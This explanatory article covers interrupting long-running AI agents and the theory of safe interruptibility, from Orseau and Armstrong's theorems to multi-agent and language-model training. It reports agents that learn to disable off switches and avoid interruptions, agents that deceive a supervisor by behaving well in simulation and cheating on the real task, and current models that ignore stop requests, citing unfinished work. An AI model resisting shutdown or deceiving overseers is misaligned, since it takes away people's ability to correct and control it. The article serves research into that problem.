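# What happens to a long-running AI agent's plan when a person interrupts it

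## What does it mean to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop until it finishes or someone stops it. The tools let it run commands, edit files, open web pages and use outside services, and a single request can lead to hundreds of actions. People seldom leave an agent alone throughout a long task. They halt it when it heads the wrong way, add a detail they forgot, refuse it permission to run a command, or do part of the work themselves. Each of these is an interruption because the person steps in before the agent has finished.

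Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Stopping the agent late in one of these long turns puts much more work at risk than stopping it during a typical turn.

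Safety researchers have asked whether an agent that learns would come to resist being switched off, and have proved that some kinds would not. That is a separate question from what happens to the interrupted task, which depends on how the agent runs.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness provides the tools and manages the context, which is the text the model can read at a given moment.

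*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working folder, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

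Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the model writes a closing message. The task takes four passes through the loop, and the last produces only text.

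Codex sends the full history with every request, so the server doesn't need to store the conversation. The model does nothing between calls. An agent is therefore very easy to pause in the sense that anyone who has the history can send it again the next day, but problems arise from what the history leaves out.

In these agents, the plan is usually just text, not a separate component with a list of goals that an engineer could save and reload. Codex has a tool named `update_plan`, but it only writes out a list of steps, which stays in the history like any other call. Even such lists are becoming less common. Vaughan (2026) reports in a third-party blog post, *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, that Codex switched the tool off by default at the end of August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Todo tracking*, Claude Code offers its to-do list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6,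 Haiku 4.5 and older models, and newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. For those newer models, the plan is spread across the user's request, the model's messages and reasoning, and any notes it wrote to a file.

### The four parts of task state

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert 40 configuration files from an old format to a new one, keeping the comments in them and testing as it goes. The agent has converted the first 16 files and posted a progress update on the team's issue tracker. A test of those 16 is running in the background. The user presses stop while a command is halfway through rewriting file 17.

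Task state is everything someone would need to carry on from there. Its four parts hold the following at that moment.

| Part of task state | What exists at file 17 |
|---|---|
| Record in the context | The request, the contents of the files the agent has read, 16 conversions with their results, the call that started the test, and a call to rewrite file 17 with no result yet |
| Reasoning not yet written down | The discovery, made while reading file 17, that the old format puts the day before the month, so that files 5 and 9 need redoing |
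| Changes already made | 16 new files, half of file 17, and a comment on the issue tracker (23 files remain untouched) |
| Operations still running | The test, with its partial output and temporary files |

The record is the easiest part to keep. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's disk. But the context can differ from this record. When the context nears its size limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary (compaction), and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. If compaction happened around file 12, the context may no longer include the user's request to keep the comments, although the request is still on disk. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the same distinction for a hosted service, which stores the log of events separately from both the harness and the sandbox, the closed-off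 environment in which the agent's commands run. In an earlier design, all three shared one container, and when the container failed, the session was lost.

Current models reason before they answer and often between tool calls. Claude returns this reasoning in separate blocks, and Anthropic's *Thinking* explains who can read them. Newer models hide the text by default, and a developer who asks for it gets a summary. The full version comes as an encrypted string that the harness must send back unchanged during a tool-using turn. So the discovery about files 5 and 9 exists, but in a form the user cannot read.

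Another model may also be unable to read the agent's reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot use the reasoning blocks of Claude Fable 5.1. If a user switches from Fable to Opus halfway through the files, the service drops those blocks and Opus works without them, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Switching back restores them unless someone has deleted them. On some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the service strips all earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, so the next instruction is enough to erase the discovery. "Not yet written down" therefore means absent from any text that a person or a successor could read. Stopping a model mid-reply also loses the rest of the reply, because the model produces its output piece by piece and had not yet generated the remainder.

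Changes to files and outside services persist whatever happens to the conversation. Bolin points out that these changes are often a coding agent's main product. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, but its snapshots don't cover databases, deployments or comments on an issue tracker. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a run of several hundred calls could contain a few.

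Operations still running include background commands and subagents, which are additional copies of a model that handle part of the job for the agent. The test in the example may finish a minute after the stop and leave a report that no one reads, or it may end early and leave temporary files behind. Products differ in how a stop affects these processes.

The parts can also be inconsistent with one another. For example, the record contains a call to rewrite file 17 but no result. A successor can't tell from the record whether the file is untouched, partly rewritten or fully rewritten, so it has to open the file to check.

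### Four ways to step in

A **stop** ends the run at whatever point it has reached. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for the next instruction. The key works at any moment, so a stop can interrupt a write, which is how file 17 was left half finished.

A **correction** changes the request while the work continues. The user types a message, and Claude Code passes it to the model as soon as the current tool calls finish, so file 17 would be complete before the model read the message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests web-browsing agents on three kinds of correction, which it terms addition, revision and retraction. For the 40 files, an addition might be "put a version number at the top of each file", a revision "I meant version 3 of the format, not version 2", and a retraction "don't bother with the comments".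 The retraction leaves all 16 converted files usable, the addition requires the agent to edit each of them again, and the revision may make every one of them wrong. In the paper's tests, web pages and half-filled forms stay as the agent left them after a correction, and the agent has to make any needed fixes itself.

In a **pause for approval**, the harness interrupts after the model proposes an action and asks the person to allow it before it runs. The action therefore cannot be left half done, though the background test keeps running. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a tool result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

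These pauses are getting rarer. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that on most of its plans an automated check would review actions in place of the user. Users then have to rely more on interruptions they think to start themselves.

In a **takeover**, the user does some of the work and hands the task back. For example, the user might finish file 17 by hand, fix a mistake in file 3, and then tell the agent to continue from file 18. The agent's context still contains the old text of file 3, but Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file the agent has read changes on disk. The note only covers changes to files, so if the user has also closed the ticket on the issue tracker, it helps to tell the agent.

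Corrections seem to be the most common type of interruption that people start themselves. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 5% the person changed the requirements. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, which is the closest category to a takeover. These figures depend on a model's sorting and come from one product, used mostly for software.

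### Some reinforcement learning

The theory of safe interruptibility concerns agents that learn by trial and error, and its terms come from reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a **state**, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. This is broader than task state, since it includes files the agent has never opened. The agent takes an **action**, receives a number called a **reward**, and arrives in a new state. A **policy** is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

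The agent tries to maximise its total future reward, usually with **discounting**, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The total is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ... If γ is 0.9 and finishing the conversion earns a reward of 1, finishing after a three-step delay is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. An interruption that adds five steps lowers that to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. An agent that learns from such totals can therefore have a reason to avoid interruptions, even though nobody meant to give it one.

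Many learning agents choose actions by estimating a value Q(s, a), the discounted total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. The two main families of method make different assumptions about how the agent will act after that. **On-policy** learning uses the behaviour the agent actually follows. Sarsa, the standard example, moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent took there. **Off-policy** learning uses the best behaviour available, even while the agent follows some other behaviour. Q-learning, the standard example, moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a), where the maximum is over all actions a in s′.

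Suppose a person forces the agent to halt half the time in the next state, where continuing is worth 10 and halting is worth 0. The step to that state brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values the step at 0.9 × 10 = 9, as it would if the person were absent. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the halts, and values the step at 4.5. The Sarsa agent may therefore learn to take a route on which nobody interrupts it. Much of the theory of safe interruptibility depends on this difference between the two algorithms.

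### Acceptance and survival

Two questions about an interruption are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent accepts it, meaning that it stops or changes course without resisting or learning to avoid future interruptions. The second is whether whoever resumes the task can reach the right result without losing or repeating finished work.

An agent can be good at stopping promptly and bad at keeping the task in order, or the reverse. The agent with the 40 files may halt as soon as the user presses the key and still leave file 17 broken, a test report unread and no readable record of the problem in files 5 and 9. An agent that ignored the key and continued to file 40 would have kept the task in good order.

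Zou and colleagues describe a milder failure on a map website. An agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university. After it has filled in a starting point and requested the route, the user adds that the trip starts somewhere else. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the times for the wrong journey.

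## What do the theorems on safe interruptibility guarantee?

The theorems address whether an agent that learns from its rewards will come to avoid interruptions. They go back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The paper's opening example is a robot that can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. A robot that learns from this experience has a reason to stay in and sort boxes, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable the button that stops it.

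Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function describes the task correctly, and ask only whether the interruptions themselves push the agent towards behaviour nobody wanted.

### Interrupting by changing the policy

Their approach temporarily overrides the agent's choice of actions and leaves the environment unchanged. The robot heads for the door because a different policy is choosing its moves, but in the data the agent learns from, those moves look like the agent's own.

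An **interruption scheme** specifies when to interrupt, how reliably, and what the agent does instead. The initiation function I(h) takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when an operator sends a stop signal or a robot nears a cliff, and 0 otherwise. The number θₜ, also between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the chance that an interruption takes effect at step t. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the agent's actions during an interruption, such as backing away from the cliff or standing still.

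The interruption operator, INTθ, combines these with the agent's own policy π to give an interruptible policy. After history h, that policy takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

If the operator has pressed the button (I(h) = 1) and θₜ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. The draw is independent at every step.

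θ does not measure how often people press the button. It is the chance that the button works once someone has pressed it, and the designers set it as part of the agent.

### The definition

The optimal policy, π*, earns the most reward if nobody ever interrupts the agent. The "int-optimal" policy earns the most given that interruptions will continue, and in the warehouse it may mean staying indoors. An ordinary learner that maximises its reward would move towards the int-optimal policy. Orseau and Armstrong instead take π* as the standard. A safely interruptible agent eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again, whatever interruptions it meets while learning.

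To state this precisely, let hₜ be the history up to step t of an agent that follows the interruptible policy INTθ(π). Let V*(hₜ) be the expected discounted reward from continuing optimally after that history without interruptions, and Vπ(hₜ) the expected discounted reward from continuing with the agent's own policy, also without interruptions. The strong form of safe interruptibility requires that, with probability 1,

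V*(hₜ) − Vπ(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

The weak form requires only that the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to 0. An agent can therefore keep making mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to 0. Both forms require that, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence θₜ that rises to 1 satisfies the condition.

In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) describes interruptibility as safe policy change. He contrasts it with corrigibility, or safe value change, in which an agent doesn't try to avoid or cause changes to its values.

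Both values in the definition start from the same history, so the difference between them doesn't include work that the interruption destroyed. If a stop leaves file 17 half rewritten in the earlier example of the 40 configuration files, the optimal policy in the comparison also starts with file 17 half rewritten. This kind of comparison comes from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Lattimore and Hutter describe an extreme case there, in which an agent that has walked into a terrible state with no way out counts as optimal because no policy could do better from that state. An agent can therefore be safely interruptible even if every interruption ruins its task.

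People now often use "interruptibility" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions, with no way for the agent to tamper with the controls. The 2016 definition doesn't cover reversing an action.

### An agent that avoids the button

Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that the int-optimal policy can fail the test. The states are s₁ and s₂, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent starts in s₁. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to s₂, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in s₁. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

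Without interruptions, the agent should always take a. That earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. Taking b forever in s₁ earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now suppose interruptions take effect with probability θ. An agent that takes a still earns 1 on its first step, but on the second it expects only 1 − θ. Even if every later step paid the full 1, the total would be

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2.

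At θ = 0.5 this upper bound is 1.75, and the true value is lower because later visits to s₂ bring more interruptions. Taking b in s₁ is still worth 1.8, since nobody interrupts the agent there. The bound is below 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.4, so an agent that takes interruptions into account prefers b for all such θ.

That agent never enters s₂ again, so it is never interrupted. Its policy has a value of 1.8 at every step, while the optimal policy has a value of 2. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, and neither does its average, so the int-optimal policy fails even the weak form of the definition. Every permitted schedule has this problem because θ has to rise to 1.

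Safe interruptibility can reduce the reward an agent earns. In this example, as θ approaches 1, the safely interruptible agent keeps entering s₂ and earns at most about 1.5, while an agent that avoids the button earns 1.8.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a repair

Q-learning passes the test. When an interruption forces b in s₂, the algorithm records the reward of 0 against b and leaves its estimate for a unchanged. The best action in s₂ is still a, so the algorithm's estimates in s₁ approach 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b. The estimate for a ends up higher at every value of θ below 1, as long as the algorithm keeps trying all the actions.

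Sarsa includes the forced b in its updates, so at θ = 0.5 its estimate for a in s₁ settles below 1.75. Because b is worth at least 1.8, Sarsa learns to stay in s₁. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

One change repairs Sarsa. After the agent arrives in the next state s′, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, draws an action a′ from the agent's own policy π and updates towards

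r + γQ(s′, a′),

even if an interruption made the agent do something else in s′. The agent still carries out the forced action, but that action no longer lowers the estimate for the step before it. Safe Sarsa then converges to the same values as it would without interruptions, and is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

Safe Sarsa also shows that the usual distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning is a little too coarse. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that it samples from the agent's current policy, as on-policy methods do, yet ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does. Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether the forced action enters the value it estimates. The forced action doesn't appear in the equation that Q-learning solves.

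The proofs also require an environment with finitely many states, bounded rewards, and learning updates that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy gradually stops choosing at random. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible actions. The result for Q-learning therefore doesn't cover a robot that permanently breaks an arm or an agent that emails a customer by mistake.

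*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. Its route led through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended. It could disable the interruptions by taking a longer path and stepping on a button. After a million training steps, A2C, an on-policy agent, had learned to use the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy agent built on Q-learning, ignored it.

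Rainbow's result depended on which action the code had it learn from. When the agent chose to move left in the corridor, the interruption replaced that move with a move up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from the move up. Otherwise, it would have learned that moving left in the corridor leads nowhere, as if the interruption were part of the building's layout. So the theorem applies only if the learning algorithm receives the action the agent actually carried out.

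### Why the button must sometimes fail

Q-learning finds the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action. If interruptions always took effect in s₂, the agent would never take action a there and could never learn that a gives a reward of 1. So θ must stay below 1 while the agent is learning, which means some presses of the button will do nothing during that time.

Orseau and Armstrong give schedules for raising θ. Suppose that on the nth visit to a state the agent's own policy picks a random action with probability c/√n, and that θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The agent tries a particular one of its m actions whenever the interruption fails (probability at least c′/√n) and the random choice falls on that action (probability c/(m√n)). The probability of both is at least cc′/(mn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, the agent will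 try the action infinitely often. If θ rose as 1 − 1/n instead, the product would shrink like 1/n¹·⁵. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the agent might eventually stop trying the action and keep a wrong estimate forever.

With c′ = 1, the button works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth. Another schedule in the paper, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on the total number of steps t. Under that schedule, the button works about 93% of the time after a million steps and needs about 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. Both schedules allow for a person who tries to interrupt at every opportunity, so a faster schedule may be enough in practice. The paper leaves open whether θ can rise faster with a guarantee.

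At each step, the interruption takes effect with probability θ, independently of the other steps, so a person who holds the button down at θ = 0.9 controls about nine steps in ten. That may be good enough for a robot sorting boxes, but a robot at the edge of a cliff can fall in a single step that the person doesn't control.

Some learning methods can fail to reach the correct estimate even if the agent tries everything infinitely often. In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong studied a method that waits until an episode ends and then corrects for interruptions by giving extra weight to outcomes they have made rare. In his example, an episode gives a reward of −1 or −3 with equal probability if nobody interrupts, so the correct estimate is −2. Interruptions force the −3 outcome, and they take effect in episode n with probability 1 − 1/(n log n). The −1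 outcome still occurs infinitely often, but each time it gets a weight of n log n, which outweighs everything the agent learned before. One version of the method then produces ever larger negative estimates, and another jumps to about −1. If the probability that interruptions take effect rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/log n, both versions converge to −2.

### An ideal agent in any computable world

Few environments are finite and allow every mistake to be reversed. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also considered an idealised agent that can face any deterministic environment a computer program could generate, however complex, including those where mistakes cannot be undone.

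The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, plans by weighing all computable environments. "Safely Interruptible Agents" uses an agent from Lattimore and Hutter instead, because AIXI eventually stops exploring and can settle on a poor policy. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that, with ordinary discounting, no agent can be optimal in the strong sense across all these environments. Some agents can be optimal in the weak sense, but no computer could run them, because for any agent that a computer can run, someone can write an environment that predicts each of its actions and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action.

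Orseau and Armstrong's agent works through a fixed list of all possible environments, finds the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that environment. It also occasionally acts at random for stretches that slowly get longer. Orseau and Armstrong made these stretches more frequent, which allows θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), reaching about 0.93 after a million steps. With the original frequency, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching about 0.62 after the same number of steps.

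The modified agent is provably safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent crosses environments off its list as evidence rules them out, and since it never crosses off the true one, it must eventually settle on some entry. If that entry led to a policy that kept falling short of the best, some fixed sequence of actions would expose the difference between that environment and the true one. Because the random stretches keep getting longer and interruptions sometimes fail, the agent would eventually carry out that sequence without interruption and cross the entry off. So the entry it settles on must lead to a policy that is good enough on average. Random exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so it doesn't spoil the average.

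Orseau and Armstrong offer this agent as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Interruptibility* that their approach does not solve the general problem, because it changes what an agent learns after an interruption and so does not help with an agent that foresees an interruption before any has happened.

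The theorem and Yudkowsky's objection are compatible. In the theorem, the interruption scheme is part of the agent rather than the environment, so the ideal agent plans as if its choices will always take effect and does not foresee interruptions. The theorem therefore shows that great planning ability does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to an agent whose model of the world includes its own off switch.

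### When several agents learn together

Interrupting one agent can also change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars earn reward for going fast and lose some for driving too close. If Bob's car learns to tailgate, it loses a little reward, but both cars can go faster because Adam does not dare to brake with a car right behind him. He is then afraid to brake even when it snows, although his brake still works.

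The original definition doesn't carry over to this setting, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and agents that learn together may never settle on optimal behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define **dynamic safe interruptibility** in terms of single learning steps. As before, the agents must be able to keep exploring everything while θ rises to 1. In addition, once the agents' current estimates, the state and the action are fixed, θ must have no further effect on what an agent learns from a step:

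P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here Qₜ stands for the estimates of all the agents before the step, and Qₜ₊₁ for one agent's estimates after it. The guarantee covers each update, not the final result of learning. If the agents could settle into several patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still push them towards one, because some situations will come up more often than others.

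Agents meet the condition if each of them sees what all the others did, keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions, and uses a "neutral" update rule, meaning that θ affects it only through the actions taken. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. The agents record an interruption of Adam's car as just another combination of actions. The drawback is the number of combinations to learn about, which is 100,000 in every state for five agents with ten actions each.

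For that reason, many systems use independent learners, which track only their own actions. These fail the condition even with Q-learning. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1, and the second agent already prefers 1. If the first plays 0, it earns a reward only when the second is not interrupted and picks 0 at random. This happens with probability (1 − θ)ε/2, where θ is the probability that an agent is interrupted and ε is the probability that it chooses at random. With ε = 0.2, the probability of a reward falls from 10% without interruptions to 1% at θ = 0.9. The first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore drops because of interruptions to the second agent, which the first cannot observe.

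El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by sending every agent a signal when any of them is interrupted, so they can all discard that step. Discarding data is risky in general. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which action b is worth γ/2 and action a only γ/3, because action a sometimes leads to a bad state. If people interrupt every episode that reaches the bad state, and the learner deletes those episodes, action a seems never to lead there. Its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3, and the agent switches to it, which brings more interruptions. Discarding single steps avoids this because, in the model of El Mhamdi and colleagues, an interruption affects only which action an agent takes. Once the state and the actions are fixed, what happens next doesn't depend on whether the step was interrupted.

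The pruning discards a lot of data. With two agents, if people try to interrupt both at every step and θ is 0.9, only 1% of steps remain. In the reviews of the paper that NIPS published (2017), one referee thought the pruning "overly strong" and noted that the analysis covers only agents that store their estimates in a table. Another asked whether the new definition implies the original one, or the reverse, which the published paper does not answer.

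### Moving the agent into a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a different method that hides the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation of its surroundings, where it continues its task and keeps earning reward. Meanwhile, a person can steer the real robot to safety.

Returning control to the agent is difficult because the person may have left the robot far from its work. If the agent took over immediately, it would lose reward on the way back and could learn from that loss to avoid the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore use a copy of the agent that doesn't learn to take the robot back to work, while the original stays in the simulation and continues to learn. The original takes over again only when the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever observed.

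The experiment used a grid world where the agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and a simulated person pressed the button 50 times. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to walk over and disable it, and scored 9,945. With the simulation and the staged return, it left the button alone and scored 9,967, the highest possible total. Without the staged return, the score fell to 9,758. The agent still left the button alone in that layout, but it disabled the button every time after a small change to the rewards and the button's position.

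This agent used Q-learning, so it should have ignored even the ordinary button if the 2016 theorem applied. The theorem probably did not apply because the agent did not record the remote-controlled moves as its own actions. Leike and colleagues had to build this recording into Rainbow to meet the same condition.

Riedl and Harrison have no proof that their method always works. It needs a simulation that the agent cannot tell from reality, and it offers no safety guarantee if the agent can inspect and change its own code. The perfect score includes reward from the simulation. In the grid world, the robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from its work or on the way back to it. Without the simulated reward, its total would have been roughly 7,100 by the same scoring.

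## Do those guarantees cover agents built on language models?

The guarantees cover little of what such an agent does while it works. The theorems describe an agent that keeps learning as people interrupt it. A language model does nearly all its learning in training, and then works with fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Stopping it halfway through a task doesn't change its weights, so it learns nothing from the stop in the theorems' sense. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes the same distinction between training an agent, when how to treat interventions matters, and judging a trained policy, when it doesn't.

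Orseau and Armstrong regarded a fixed policy as the easy case. If an algorithm found the optimal policy first and developers added the interruption operator afterwards, the result would be safely interruptible. But nobody can show that a language model's policy is optimal, and people rarely interrupt a language model the way the operator does.

The theorems could still matter during training, for instance if developers used runs that people had interrupted. Even then, they concern the limit of endless learning, so they don't rule out any finite number of ruined runs. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the agent to return to every state again and again, but a language model almost never reads exactly the same context twice. Under the schedule θ = 1 − c′/√n with c′ = 1, the button does nothing on the first visit to a state, so nobody could ever interrupt an agent that never repeated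 a state.

### Interruptions as text

In the theorems, a forced move looks like the agent's own choice. Pressing Escape in Claude Code comes close to this, because the harness halts the agent whatever the model would have done next. But when work resumes, the model reads a record that contains a cut-off tool call, followed by whatever the person typed. Other interruptions are text from the start, such as the rejection message the model gets when a person refuses to let it run a command. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes chat software that interrupts a model by closing its unfinished message and inserting a new one from the user.

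The model can therefore react to an interruption within the same run, without any learning. If a person twice refuses permission for a command, the model might skip that step or look for a command that needs no permission. The definition of safe interruptibility covers neither reaction. A model may also foresee an interruption, which is the situation that worried Yudkowsky. For example, it may read in its instructions that the session ends at five o'clock.

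The model also has to judge whether the message is genuine. Orseau and Armstrong wanted people to be able to interrupt an agent only in ways its designers had specified, such as a digitally signed message. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid requests to stop in files and database results that agents read during their tasks. When the agents had no way to check where the requests came from, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. Current models usually stop when an authorised person asks, but some carry on, and some of those give unfinished work as the reason.

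### Which algorithms ignore interruptions

The proofs for practical algorithms cover methods that estimate the value of each action. Developers commonly train language-model agents with **policy gradients**, which instead adjust the model's choices directly. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names one such method, GRPO, as the dominant baseline for agents and lists another, PPO, for interactive agents.

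Orseau and Armstrong left open whether safe interruptibility is easy to achieve in methods that search directly for a policy. Leike and colleagues later listed policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible. They cited Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper for this, although it proves this only for Sarsa.

The best indication of what to expect comes from Langlois and Everitt, who studied agents whose chosen action may be changed before it takes effect. They showed that an agent's response to these changes depends on the objective its learning algorithm satisfies in the long run. Q-learning and "Virtual Sarsa", their version of Safe Sarsa, solve equations that don't include the changed actions, so they act as if nobody intervened. "Empirical Sarsa", the ordinary kind, accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies try variations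 of a policy and keep whatever scores best, so they account for every intervention that affects the score.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small version of the off-switch gridworld and in another of Leike and colleagues' environments, where an agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. In the original version, the agent earns 5 points for the whisky and 50 for the gold, but it moves at random most of the time after drinking. A third test added a supervisor.

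| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Avoids the real task and cheats in a simulation |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats on the real task |

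In the supervisor test, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulation. Honest work earns 2 on the real task and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 on the real task and 1 in the simulation. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Agents trained with evolution strategies earned the most by learning to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that ignored the supervisor may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures show that the reward is wrong.

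None of the four is a policy-gradient method. Like evolution strategies, policy gradients push towards a higher total reward, so an agent trained with them would probably also learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. The 2017 gridworld result is consistent with this, since A2C, the agent that learned to disable its off switch, combines a policy gradient with a learned estimate of value. But that was a single small experiment, and its agent was very different from a language model.

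Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose whether an algorithm treats an intervention as a changed action or as part of the environment. When a language model trains on its own actions and receives interruptions as text, the interruptions are part of the environment by default. Training then rewards the model for avoiding interruptions that lower its score.

### Plan A and plan B

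Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. Plan A scores 1 if the agent finishes, but people interrupt half of its runs, and those score 0. Plan B always scores 0.6. Plan A would be better without interruptions, but they lower its average to 0.5, so training the agent to maximise its recorded score leads it to choose plan B.

In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The choices in an attempt become more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. Say four attempts follow plan A and four follow plan B, and people interrupt two of the A attempts. The A attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the B attempts score 0.6 each, and the average is 0.55. The two finished A attempts are each 0.45 above the average and the two interrupted ones are each 0.55 below it, for a total of −0.2. The four B attempts are each 0.05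 above it, for a total of +0.2, so the update makes plan B more likely. GRPO also divides the differences by the spread of the scores, which doesn't change the direction of the update.

An obvious fix is to drop the interrupted runs. The remaining six average 0.73, with the two A runs above that and the B runs below it, so training moves back to A. This is the right fix if interruptions have nothing to do with how well the run was going.

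Suppose instead that plan A goes wrong half the time, and people stop exactly those runs. The stopped runs would have scored 0 anyway, so A is worth 0.5 and B is the better plan. The scores in the training data are the same as before. Dropping the interrupted runs makes A look worth 1, and the model learns the worse plan. If people are less accurate, the bias is smaller but doesn't disappear. If they stop 80% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones, the remaining A runs average 0.82.

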